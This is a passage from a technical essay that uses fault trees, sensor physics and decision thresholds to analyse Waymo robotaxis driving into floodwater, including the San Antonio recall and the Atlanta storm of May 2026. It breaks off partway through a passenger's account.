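| *L*<sub>1</sub> | An operating limit covers every stretch of road that a flash flood can make untraversable |
| *L*<sub>2</sub> | The closure reaches every car before the water can make the road untraversable |
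| *L*<sub>3</sub> | No car enters a stretch that its map marks as closed, even in the middle of a trip |
| *D* | The ADS recognises water on the road from at least the car's stopping distance |
| *P*<sub>1</sub> | The rule to stop for possibly untraversable water applies on every road where the car may drive |
| *P*<sub>2</sub> | The car stops unless the ADS has good evidence that the water is traversable |
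| *P*<sub>3</sub> | Stopping for such water ranks above every goal except those that the specification names |
| *B* | The ADS plans each stop for the grip that a wet road offers |

Engineers can meet some of these requirements in more than one way. The requirement against *D* is that a car travelling at 40 mph recognise water from 62 metres away, given the delay and braking assumed earlier. If the sensors can recognise water from only 45 metres away in heavy rain, the car can still meet the requirement by slowing down. Solving 0.5*v* + *v*²/6 = 45 gives a speed of 15 m/s, or about 34 mph.

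The table's requirement for *P*<sub>2</sub> makes a car stop when it cannot judge the water's depth. A rule that called for a stop only when the water was probably too deep would let the car drive on.

The requirement against *P*<sub>3</sub> must allow exceptions, because braking hard in front of a lorry following too closely may be worse than rolling a few metres into the edge of the water. To name the exceptions, engineers have to compare the two dangers in advance.

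All the requirements in the lower half of the table favour stopping, because they come from a tree whose only unwanted event is entering the water. The car on North Lamar may have met all of them and still blocked a lane because of a puddle. An analyst who wants to limit such stops needs a second tree, with "the car stops in a live lane without need" as its top event. Negating that tree would give a requirement that moves the threshold in *P*<sub>2</sub> in the opposite direction, and the engineers would have to set the threshold with both requirements in mind.

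The table also doesn't cover a car that enters a shallow lane before the flood rises around it, which is one way to understand the spokesman's remark about rising waters. The lane was traversable when the car entered, so the top event never occurs. A tree for that accident would have as its top event a car remaining in a lane that becomes untraversable. It would lead to different requirements, such as monitoring the water level after entry and backing out while the tyres still grip.

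## Where detection ends and driving policy begins

A car can detect water without measuring its depth. If the software in San Antonio estimated the depth at ten centimetres when it was half a metre, driving on slowly was a sensible response to that estimate. The fault would then lie in perception, even though Waymo reported that the car had detected "potentially untraversable" water.

The definition of a detection failure leaves room for this objection. It refers to the hazard, and the hazard is untraversable water, not water in general. The fault tree has no event for a car that detects the water in time but rates it as harmless, so it needs one beside *D*:

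- *E*: the ADS detects the water in time but puts the probability that it is untraversable too low

The formula becomes

*T* = *W*(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>3</sub>)(*D* + *E* + *P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>3</sub> + *B*)

and the number of minimal cut sets rises from 15 to 18.

Glen Chou of Georgia Tech gave the objection some support after the Atlanta flood of May 2026. He told WSB-TV (2026) that cars generally don't carry equipment to measure a puddle's depth and struggle to estimate it precisely. WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026) reported that the recalled software might mistake floodwater for asphalt. That claim conflicts with the filing NHTSA published, in which the cars do detect the flooded lane. Chou's comments are consistent with the filing.

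### What the sensors get back from water

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters a lidar's laser pulse in all directions, so some of it returns to the car. Calm water reflects much of the pulse away from the car. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models this loss on wet roads with the laws of refraction, which also show how quickly the loss grows with distance. A pulse from a sensor 2 metres above the road hits water 10 metres ahead at an angle of about 11 degrees to the surface, which reflects about 30% of it away. At 71 metres, the angle is 1.6 degrees and the surface reflects about 84%. Light that reaches the road must cross the surface again on its way back, so at that distance at most 3% of the pulse remains after both crossings, even in perfectly clear water.

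In *FRED*, a collection of recordings from flooded Australian roads, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) found that lidar often returned no reliable points from most of the water, so a flood appeared mainly as a gap in the lidar data where the road should be.

A hole in the lidar data is ambiguous evidence, because a thin film of water can also remove the echo. The manufacturer rates their car's lidar to detect dark surfaces reliably at up to 45 metres, so at 71 metres even dry asphalt might leave a gap. Its beams are also 0.7 degrees apart, so from 2 metres above a flat road, two neighbouring beams would land about 50 and 72 metres ahead and could miss a 15-metre flooded stretch between them. Waymo's lidars may well have a longer range and finer resolution, but their beams hit distant water at the same shallow angle.

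*Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) describes how a lidar pulse can bounce off glass onto an object and return by the same path, so that the lidar places the object behind the glass. By analogy, a van reflected in a flood would appear as points beneath the road. These points could show that the surface is reflective, but how far down they appear would depend on the van's height, not the water's depth.

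Cameras can record water at greater distances, but its colour and texture depend on what it reflects. In *AGSENet*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to look for these reflections. But wet asphalt also produces glare, which *PolarVis* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the effects that obscure boundaries in ordinary images. Polarisation cameras help to separate reflections from the surface beneath by recording the direction in which light waves vibrate, but they cost more and need more calibration. In tests on plastic bottles floating in waterways, Batista, Bourbon and Pradalier (2025), in *Evaluation of Polarimetric Fusion for Semantic Segmentation in Aquatic Environments*, found that polarisation suppressed false detections caused by reflections but risked introducing new ones. Even a perfect outline of the water would not give its depth, since muddy water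 can look the same at ten centimetres as at a metre.

Radar works in the dark, but rain weakens its signal and adds its own echoes. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), rain affects millimetre-wave radar more than other weather does, because raindrops are often about as large as the wavelength. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* (2026) describes a radar that measures water levels very precisely, but it is mounted above the water. It also measures only the height of the surface, so finding the depth requires knowing the height of the ground.

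### Working out the depth from other evidence

A survey on a dry day can supply the height of the road. Still water is level, so its surface is at the same height as the road at the water's edge. Suppose that, in the stored map, the road is 12.40 metres above sea level at the edge and 11.95 metres at the lowest point of the dip. The water there is 45 centimetres deep, which exceeds the still-water limits for both small and large passenger cars. The car can calculate this depth from the map and the position of the edge, without an echo from the water.

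The accuracy of the calculated depth depends on the road's slope. If the road falls by 5 centimetres per metre, placing the water's edge 2 metres too far along changes the calculated depth by 10 centimetres. Floods can also make it harder for a car to find its position on the map. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods of recognising a place from a camera image, counting a match within 10 metres as correct. All eight were right every time on dry roads, but on flooded roads their success rates fell by between 5 and 18 percentage points on average. Even a correct match could be 10 metres out, which would change the calculated depth by half a metre on the same slope. Corrected satellite positioning would be accurate enough, since it located their research car to within about 5 centimetres.

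The calculation fails if the water is moving fast enough that its surface is no longer level, or if the current has washed the road away. A simple list of crossings known to flood avoids these problems. The list doesn't give the water's depth, but water the car detects at a listed crossing is more likely to be deep.

Other vehicles can serve as gauges, because software that recognises a wheel can estimate how much of it is under water. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to estimate depth from objects of known size. The average error was about 12 centimetres with stop signs and 25 with a general-purpose model, GPT-4 Vision. A later system that also had a database of object sizes reduced the error to about 8. Fuad and Qian write that water can enter the battery of an electric car at a depth of 15 to 25 centimetres, so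 underestimating the depth by 12 centimetres can ruin the battery in a crossing that looked safe. On an empty road at night, there may be no object of known size to measure against.

Some off-road vehicles have wading sensors, which measure the distance down to the water beside the car. They are useful for deciding when to reverse, but they give a reading only once the car has reached the water.

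### Error rates in recent research

Malone and colleagues drove a Renault Zoe by hand as close to floods as was safe at five sites around Brisbane. They collected about 5,340 samples, each with camera, lidar and position data, and tested existing detectors on the camera images. They scored the detectors by intersection over union, which is the area that both the software and the human labellers marked as water, divided by the area that either marked. The two most promising detectors were a network they trained on the Mount Cotton recordings, which has a component that concentrates on reflections, and V-Flood, which its developers had trained to monitor urban floods.

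| Site | Reflection network | V-Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton (puddles, used for training) | 87% | 30% |
| Cambogan | 31% | 19% |
| Holmview | 19% | 20% |
| Pullenvale (running stream) | 18% | 20% |
| Dairy Creek | 7% | 43% |

These averages are inflated, because an image with no water scores 100% if the software marks none. All the detectors had trouble with distant water. They also marked shadows and uneven road surfaces as water, which would cause needless braking in a driverless car. Waymo has far more driving data than these researchers, so its detectors may do much better. Still, the results show that a detector that works well on one flooded road can fail on another.

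Other researchers estimate a flood's depth from an image. In *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a reference object, judge where the waterline meets it and choose one of four levels: no flooding, below 15 centimetres, 15 to 30 centimetres, or above 30 centimetres. Where there is no reference object, the model uses cues such as ripples and murkiness. It chose the right level for 92% of 200 test images and correctly separated low risk from high risk, divided at 15 centimetres, in 97.5%. On 1,000 images from street cameras in Tianjin, its four-level accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower. The human labellers disagreed mostly about whether water was above or below 30 centimetres, which is also the still-water limit for a small car.

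Fuad and Qian report an average depth error of less than 1 centimetre for their model, FloodLlama. They trained it on about 190,000 synthetic images of seven types of vehicle in water up to 40 centimetres deep, so none of the images showed water deep enough to cover a wheel. The model reached 98.6% accuracy on real images. Neither project tested whether a car approaching at 40 mph could estimate the depth early enough to stop.

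### How much distance the car needs

The earlier stopping distance of 62 metres from 40 mph assumed a delay of half a second. A full second is more realistic if the software must detect water in several frames before it brakes, since water detection is uncertain. The car travels 17.9 metres in that second and about 53 more while braking, for a total of about 71.

| Delay | Braking | Stopping distance from 40 mph |
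|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 71 m |
| 2.6 s | 3 m/s² | 100 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 45 m |

The 2.6-second delay comes from *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), which describes a detector for farm vehicles built from inexpensive computers. About one response in a hundred took at least that long. The detector recognised about 81% of the flooded frames in tests on recordings made in daylight without heavy rain. Larsen and Moghaddam consider the delays acceptable on a farm track but a limitation at higher speeds.

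With the one-second delay, the earlier car that recognises water at 45 metres still stops in time from 25 mph, but from 40 mph it enters the water at about 28 mph instead of 23 mph. Late detection would therefore cause trouble mainly on faster roads, but a driving policy that treats those roads differently would too. The fact that Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads does not favour either explanation.

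At 71 metres from the water, the car can slow down and judge the depth later. Slowing to 15 mph cuts its stopping distance to 14 metres, so it can examine the water from much closer before it has to stop or continue. If it still has no reliable depth estimate at 14 metres, better sensing can no longer help, and the driving policy has to determine what the car does despite the uncertainty.

### When to stop without knowing the depth

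Let *p* be the probability that the water is untraversable, given all the evidence the car has. If the car stops and the water was in fact traversable, it incurs the cost of a needless stop, *C*<sub>stop</sub>. If it enters and the water is untraversable, it incurs *C*<sub>enter</sub>. Taking the cost of a correct choice as zero, the expected costs are

stopping: (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>stop</sub>

entering: *pC*<sub>enter</sub>

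Stopping is the better choice when *pC*<sub>enter</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>stop</sub>, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>stop</sub> / (*C*<sub>stop</sub> + *C*<sub>enter</sub>)

If entering is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold is about 9% for a ratio of 10 and about 0.1% for a ratio of 1,000.

At such a low threshold, most stops can be needless and still be correct. Suppose that one in a thousand of the wet scenes a car meets is untraversable, and that its software classifies 97.5% of both kinds of scene correctly, in line with the two-level result of Zhou and colleagues. When the software reports high risk,

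*p* = (0.001 × 0.975) / (0.001 × 0.975 + 0.999 × 0.025) ≈ 3.8%

About 26 out of 27 reports are false alarms, but the car should stop for all of them because *p* is 3.8%, which is above the 1% threshold. With the same sensors, *p* rises to 81% if the report comes at a crossing listed on the map during a flash flood warning, where one wet scene in ten might be untraversable.

Needless stops can cause harm. For example, Campbell (2026) reported in November, in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, that Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets had caused traffic jams in San Francisco. The harm is probably greater on a fast road, because another vehicle could hit the stopped car from behind. If a needless stop does five times as much harm at 40 mph as at 25 mph and the harm from entering the water stays the same, the threshold for stopping rises from 1% to 4.8%. A somewhat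 higher threshold on fast roads can therefore be reasonable, but entering the water at higher speed is also more dangerous, which lowers the threshold again.

The rule weakens the objection that the San Antonio car could not have determined the depth. Without a measurement, *p* should be close to the share of similar scenes in which the water turns out to be too deep, rather than near zero. During a flash flood, that share is unlikely to be below 1%. If "potentially untraversable" was the software's own label, the software had detected the danger, and the fault more likely lay in how the policy used the label. If the phrase is only Waymo's later description, *E* remains possible.

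### A bad estimate or a bad threshold

If the car logged *p*, its estimated probability that the water was untraversable, an investigator can tell whether detection or driving policy was at fault. Suppose *p* was 30% when the car drove on. The threshold for stopping must have been higher than that, so the car behaved as if entering untraversable water were less than 2.4 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Few engineers would defend that ratio, so the threshold was wrong. If *p* was 0.2%, the car was right to continue given its estimate, and the investigator should ask why the estimate was so low.

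Larsen and Moghaddam's detector shows how such a log can work. For each frame, it calculates a score from the camera image and adjusts it for temperature, humidity and pressure. It labels the frame "some water" if the adjusted score is at least 0.15 and "flooded" if it is at least 0.40. An image score of 0.30 therefore counts as some water in neutral weather, but as flooded in their simulated wet weather, which adds 0.14. The system records the intermediate values for every frame, and replaying the same recording gives the same decisions. An investigator can see whether the image score was too low or the 0.40 threshold too high.

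The score in this system is not a probability, because it depends partly on how much of the image the water fills. A flat patch of road fills roughly an eighth as much of the image at 70 metres as at 35, so a distant flood gets a low score even if the software detects it with complete confidence. Before engineers can compare the score with the 1% threshold, they have to measure how often each score corresponds to water the car cannot drive through.

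A safety margin can also protect against the wrong error. Zhou and colleagues' system accepts a high-risk label without review only if its confidence is at least 70%, but accepts a low-risk label at 65%. They consider errors more serious when the model predicts high risk. For a driverless car, the low-risk label should have the stricter threshold, because a mistaken low-risk label could let the car drive into the water.

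Waymo could replay the San Antonio car's approach to the water in a simulator, changing one thing at a time. In the first replay, engineers would give the planning software the water's true depth. In the second, they would keep the original estimate but lower the threshold for stopping to 1%. The table applies only if the log shows that the car detected the water early enough to stop.

| Replay with true depth | Replay with 1% threshold | What was wrong |
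|---|---|---|
| Stops | Drives in | The estimate was below 1%, which is event *E* |
| Stops | Stops | The estimate was high enough to justify a stop, but the threshold was too high, which is *P*<sub>2</sub> |
| Drives in | Drives in | No threshold applied on this road (*P*<sub>1</sub>), or another goal outranked stopping (*P*<sub>3</sub>) |

Besides the labels and braking commands, Waymo would need the recorded sensor data, the software version, the estimate of depth or risk in each frame and the threshold in use at the time. If the software produced only a label and no probability, the second replay would instead test a rule that stops the car whenever that label appears.

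Engineers cannot tell from a single flood that an estimate of 0.2% was wrong, because water with that rating should be untraversable in about one of every 500 cases. To check the estimates, they have to group many encounters by logged probability. Of 1,000 encounters rated at 1%, about 10 should involve untraversable water. If 50 do, the software is underestimating the risk.

The behaviour of Waymo's cars in Austin suggests that such a check is worthwhile. During the storm in which one car stopped at a puddle on North Lamar, at least two others drove into a flooded stretch in the south-east of the city and stopped in the water, according to Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*. If that water was deeper than the puddle, either the estimates were poor or the threshold differed between the roads. Futurism judged the water from video clips and gave no depths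 or speed limits, so the comparison is only weak evidence for *E*.

Checking the estimates also requires the true depth in each case, and a car that stops at the edge never measures it. Engineers would have to reconstruct the depth from the waterline and a survey of the road, or the check would cover only the floods that the cars entered.

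## What the tree shows when numbers are put in

To calculate with the flood tree, an analyst needs a probability for each fault and the number of times a fleet's routes lead to impassable water. The recall report published by NHTSA contains none of these figures, so the values below are invented and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
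| *w* | Times per million trips that a planned route leads to untraversable water | 10 |
| *q*<sub>L</sub> | Probability that the operating limits fail to keep the car away | 1 |
| *q*<sub>D</sub> | Probability that the ADS does not recognise the danger in time | 0.05 |
| *q*<sub>P</sub> | Probability that it recognises the danger but commands no stop | 1 |
| *q*<sub>B</sub> | Probability that it commands a stop but the car does not achieve it | 0.01 |

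To keep the formula short, *q*<sub>L</sub> combines the three faults in the limits, and *q*<sub>P</sub> combines the three policy causes. *q*<sub>D</sub> covers a missed or late detection (*D*) and an underestimate of the danger (*E*). The last two probabilities apply only when the previous stage has worked.

A car that reaches the water stops only if it recognises the danger, commands a stop and achieves it. The probability *s* that it does not stop, and the number *N* of entries per million trips, are therefore

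*s* = 1 − (1 − *q*<sub>D</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>P</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

*N* = *w* × *q*<sub>L</sub> × *s*

With the starting values, the middle bracket is zero, so *s* is 1 and *N* is 10, meaning the car enters such water every time it meets it. The usual shortcut of adding up the cut sets would give 10.6 entries from 10 floods, because it is meant for small probabilities and one of these is not small.

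### Changing one input at a time

| Change | *q*<sub>D</sub> | *q*<sub>P</sub> | *q*<sub>L</sub> | Entries per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Detection ten times better | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Policy corrected | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Limits improved | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Policy and limits | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

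For the corrected policy, *s* = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0783, so the expected number of entries in ten floods is 0.78. Improving the limits as well multiplies that number by 0.2.

Better detection alone does not reduce the number of cars that enter flooded roads. At the start, the car fails to recognise the danger in 0.5 of the 10 entries and recognises it in the other 9.5. Cutting *q*<sub>D</sub> tenfold changes the split to 0.05 and 9.95, so an investigator would find fewer detection failures in the logs, but the total would still be 10.

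Birnbaum importance, the difference that an event makes to the top event, captures this. For detection it is

*I*(*D*) = *q*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>P</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

which is zero as long as *q*<sub>P</sub> is 1. The same formula with the letters exchanged gives the importance of braking. The values below are for one flood on the car's route, with no working limits:

| Fault | Importance when *q*<sub>P</sub> = 1 | Importance when *q*<sub>P</sub> = 0.02 |
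|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 1 | 0.08 |
| Detection | 0 | 0.97 |
| Policy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Braking | 0 | 0.93 |

Once the driving policy can stop the car, detection becomes the most important item in the table, and improving it tenfold cuts entries onto impassable roads from 0.78 to 0.35. A company that corrects its policy therefore has good reason to work on its sensors next, even if they played no part in the accident.

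The zero depends on *q*<sub>P</sub> being exactly 1, which Waymo's filing does not establish. According to the filing, the cars "may slow but not stop", so they may have stopped for some floods. If they stopped for half of the floods they recognised, *N* would be 5.3, and the tenfold better detector would reduce it to 5.1. Better detection would then help, but hardly enough to justify working on it first.

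The limits also prevent more entries while the policy is faulty (8 per million trips) than after it is corrected (0.63). According to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), engineers were still developing a permanent software fix while the interim remedy was in place. If *q*<sub>P</sub> was 1 during that time, the fourth row applies to the fleet, and fewer cars would reach a flood but every car that reached one would drive in.

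### When the same storm defeats both barriers

The figure of 0.16 comes from multiplying a 20% chance that the limits fail by a 7.8% chance that the car does not stop. This is valid only if the car stops as reliably in storms that the limits miss as in other storms. It may not, because a sudden cloudburst can flood a road before a closure takes effect, as may have happened in Atlanta in May 2026, and the same rain can obscure the cameras and weaken the lidar.

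Suppose that *q*<sub>D</sub> is 0.2 in the storms that escape the limits. It can still average 0.05 over all storms if it is 0.0125 in the others, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05. With the corrected policy, the ten floods divide as follows:

| | Storms that the limits catch | Storms that escape the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Floods per million trips | 8 | 2 |
| *q*<sub>D</sub> | 0.0125 | 0.2 |
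| Chance that a car at the water does not stop | 4.2% | 22.4% |
| Entries per million trips | 0 | 0.45 |

The total is 0.45, nearly three times the earlier 0.16, although every average is the same as before. The same averages allow totals from 0 to 0.78 entries. The total would be 0.78, the same as with no limits, if every failure to stop happened in a storm the limits didn't cover, and 0 if none did.

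The probability that both barriers fail is the probability that the limits fail times the probability that the car does not stop *given that the limits have failed*. Measuring detection over all rainy days gives the wrong number for the second factor. Problems other than weather could also link the two failures. For example, a flood crossing missing from the map could leave the road open and also leave the car without the stored road heights it might have used to calculate the depth.

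Dependence can also make the result lower than the simple product. If the limits are triggered by heavy rain, the floods they do not cover may be those that arrive from upstream under a clear sky, when cameras work well. If *q*<sub>D</sub> is 0.01 in those floods, the total falls to 0.08.

In the cloudburst example, cars miss 5% of floods before the limits take effect and 20% of those they meet afterwards, because the limits remove the easy cases. Engineers reading a fleet's records could wrongly conclude that the detector had become four times worse.

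### Where published fault trees got their numbers

Parth Bhavsar and three colleagues took the probabilities for an early driverless-car fault tree from studies on other subjects. In their *Risk Analysis of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Streams* (University Transportation Research Center, 2017), the 10% failure probability for lidar comes from a simulation, and the 1% for software from an experiment with 3,000 runs. The satellite positioning figure comes from about 14 hours of reception tests, and the figure for mistaken human commands from 115 months of NASA data. One communication figure is based on how often a Wi-Fi network of ten vehicles lost a message.

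Bhavsar and colleagues calculated a 14.22% chance that the car's automation fails during its lifetime, but they combined probabilities that cover different periods, such as those for a lost message and a broken lidar. They divided the result by an assumed lifetime of 150,000 miles, which gave about one failure per million miles from the car's own components. Adding failures due to other road users, weather and roads brought the total to 158 per million miles. About 134 of these came from crashes by human drivers. They assumed that a tenth of all such crashes would affect a driverless car.

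Bhavsar and colleagues had planned to revise the component figures with expert opinion, but only seven of the 140 people invited replied. Of the five who estimated the failure probability of lidar, three chose 3 to 6% and two chose more than 10%. With so few answers, the researchers left the tree unchanged and compared its ranking of causes with Californian test records. Communication failures came first in both, but problems between vehicle and passenger came sixth in the tree and second in the records. Comparing rankings cannot show whether 158 is the right order of magnitude. The researchers also assumed that the car's components fail independently of the weather, which is not true in the cloudburst example.

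A more recent case appears in Lansu Dai's thesis at the University of Ottawa and in a separate paper, *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025). Dai and Kantarci started from a permitted total of 100 collisions per billion hours. ISO 26262 sets this limit for random hardware failures, and they applied it "notionally" to software as well. They then assigned failure rates to the basic events at random within this total and refined them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on others.

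Dai and Kantarci concluded that perception was the largest contributor to collision risk, with 46.06 of the 100 failures. The structure of their tree explains most of this result. Eighteen of its basic events can each cause a collision alone, and eight of those are in the perception branch. Because all eighteen have similar rates, between 4.4 and 6.6 per billion hours, perception's share is close to eight eighteenths, or 44%. If they had divided decision-making into eight events and perception into three, decision-making would probably have come first.

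One of the eighteen events is "weather", with a rate of 4.48 per billion hours. Bad weather is far more common than that, so the number must refer to weather that leads to a collision. It combines how often bad weather occurs with how badly the car handles it, which the flood tree treats as separate quantities.

Dai and Kantarci offer their figures to designers as targets, and the figures are more useful that way. A designer can assign each part of a car a share of the permitted risk before anyone knows how often that part fails. But targets cannot show which part of an existing car is the most dangerous.

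Dai's second case study covers failures to detect objects. Dai took some of the probabilities from tests of a lidar detector on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and the rest from the literature and expert judgement. The Bayesian network here links weather and obstructed views to missed objects. When Dai assumed that a detection failure had occurred, the probability of adverse weather rose from 37.8% to 45.8%.

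The thesis overstates the weather's contribution to detection failures by putting it at 45.8%, because the weather was already bad in 37.8% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the two figures imply that a detection failure is about 1.4 times as likely in bad weather as in good. The flood calculation requires a ratio of this kind, but Dai's is for ordinary objects such as cars and pedestrians.

A network of this kind could also represent the cloudburst. The type of storm would be a single node linked to both the operating limits and detection, and the calculation would add up the entries for each type, as in the table of storms above.

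### What a better estimate would need

Other researchers have measured the probabilities, assumed them or excluded some of the faults. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes them from experiments under nominal conditions, which would be of little use for floods. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that a car overlooks one hazard in 1,000 or one in 10,000 and compares the resulting accident rates. The comparison shows how sensitive the accident rate is to the assumption, and the invented values here serve the same purpose.

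*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates how perception errors lead to collisions but leaves out planning errors, on the grounds that a formal safety framework can keep them from causing harm. Doing the same in the flood tree would mean setting *q*<sub>P</sub> to 0. The starting values would then give 0.6 entries per million trips instead of 10. Nearly all of the remaining entries would be due to detection failures, so an engineer would conclude that the car needed better sensors.

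An operator could estimate *w* by reconstructing which roads were impassable in past storms and counting the planned routes that crossed them. It could estimate *q*<sub>L</sub> by replaying the same storms through its closure system. It would need recordings of floods that the limits had not covered to estimate *q*<sub>D</sub>, and braking tests on wet roads to estimate *q*<sub>B</sub>.

Ordinary driving would be a slow way to measure *q*<sub>P</sub>. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.02, cars would have to recognise about 149 floods and command a stop at every one. At the invented rates, this would take about 16 million trips without operating limits, and about 93 million with limits that let through only the cloudbursts, because cars would meet fewer floods per trip.

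Simulation is faster, but testing detection and policy separately can miss failures caused by their interaction. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimates the failure probability of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, in simulated traffic. In one failure, the sun blinded the car, and the perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the vehicle ahead. The planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the vehicle. Neither part had failed badly by itself. A flood test should therefore run the whole system, from sensor data to brakes, and include cases in which the car's estimate of water depth is uncertain.

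### Whether a missing rule can have a probability

Leveson and Thomas object that software does not fail at random. Their objection applies directly to a missing rule, which has no failure rate for an analyst to look up. Dai points out that ISO 21448 sets no numerical targets comparable to the failure rates in ISO 26262, which makes it hard to apply a quantified fault tree consistently.

A missing rule does harm only when the car meets the situation the rule should have covered, and that happens at some rate. With *q*<sub>P</sub> equal to 1, the formula reduces to *N* = *w* × *q*<sub>L</sub>. Both *w* and *q*<sub>L</sub> can be measured, and neither is a software failure rate. An operator that knew the rule was missing could calculate the risk of continuing to drive, compare it across cities and seasons, and decide whether to close roads or suspend the service.

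This reply answers the objection only for gaps that somebody has identified. If nobody has thought of floods, a low calculated total is no evidence that the car is safe in them.

A gap that analysts suspect but have not confirmed is harder to handle. They might put a 5% probability on the rule being missing, and otherwise expect *q*<sub>P</sub> to be 0.02. Without operating limits, the average is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.78 = 1.24 entries per million trips. But a fleet's cars share the same software, so its true long-run rate is either 10 or 0.78, not 1.24. The 5% describes the analysts' uncertainty about the rule, not how often the software fails.

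The distinction affects what they should conclude from an accident. Suppose one car recognises a flood in time and drives in without commanding a stop. This is certain if the rule is missing and has a probability of 0.02 if it is not, so the probability that it is missing becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 72%

A second such entry, if independent of the first, raises the probability that the rule is missing to 99%. If a car with the same software instead commands a stop for a flood on the same kind of road, the probability falls to zero, because a car without the rule would have continued. Engineers who treated the first entry as a random failure would wait for more accidents to estimate its rate, but they could run the software once in a simulator to find out whether the rule exists.

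## Limits on where and when the cars drive, and the Atlanta flood of May 2026

On 20 April, before correcting its software, Waymo used the interim remedy's weather-related controls and map changes to reduce the number of floods its cars encountered.

If Waymo removes a creek crossing from the map, the crossing stays closed to its cars in all weather, so the closure cannot come too late. But this method covers only the roads that somebody thought to remove. A weather control can cover a whole city, including streets that nobody expected to flood, but it works only if it is triggered in time.

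In the formula for the flood tree,

*T* = *W*(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>3</sub>)(*D* + *E* + *P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>3</sub> + *B*)

both tools act on the first bracket, which concerns the car's exposure to floods. The second bracket concerns what the car does at the water. The report describes the interim remedy only as a change to the approved scope of operation, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy. A car that got past the new limits would presumably approach the water under the same stopping rule as the car in San Antonio.

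### The storm of 20 May

A month later, slow-moving storms settled over central Atlanta. A weather station in the Old Fourth Ward measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain between 3:50 and 5:50 pm, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). The water stayed on the roads because leaves and rubbish had collected in the drains during weeks of dry weather, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *This is why the Downtown Connector flooded during rush hour* (2026) explains. On the Downtown Connector, the highway through the city centre, the water rose within two minutes and reached the windows of one car.

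An empty Waymo also got stuck in the flood. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own operational triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) is timestamped 5:16 pm. By then 1 to 1.5 inches of rain had fallen, and flash flooding was "ongoing or expected to begin shortly". FOX 5 Atlanta gives the time of the warning as 5:52, but the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026), from 5:48, already describes the warning as in effect.

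If Waymo is right, the car was in the water before 5:16. The company did not publish the time, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is plausible because FOX 5 Atlanta reports that traffic on the Connector had stopped by 5:00, but the station's timeline dates the first camera pictures of trapped cars there to 5:32.

Accounts also differ on what the car did. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that a Waymo "was seen driving into a flooded street". Waymo said in the same story that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Both can be true, since a car that drives into deep water usually stops there. Waymo did not say whether the ADS commanded the stop or the water disabled the car, or whether the car stopped before or after entering the water.

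If the car drove into water that was already too deep, the top event occurred, and both the limits and the stopping rule failed, as in San Antonio. If it stopped at the edge and the water rose around it, the stopping rule worked but left the car in a dangerous place, and the accident belongs in the separate tree for rising water. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list flooding among nearly 30 reasons for a car to make a safe stop, and note that the resulting minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe.

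AccuWeather reported that videos showed a Waymo on North Avenue with water up to its headlights. This may not be the empty car described in Waymo's statement. Waymo referred to the rain as "today" and said the empty car had already been recovered, but AccuWeather cites a report by the broadcaster 11Alive that somebody drove the North Avenue car away at about nine the next morning.

### One passenger and three floods

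Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the city's daily newspaper, was riding in another Waymo in south-west Atlanta. Her journey normally takes 20 minutes and this time took two and a half hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the car got stuck three times:

1. It tried to pull over for safety into a church car park, which was flooded. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
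2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed. It jerked, stood still for 5 to 10 minutes and then pulled out on its own.
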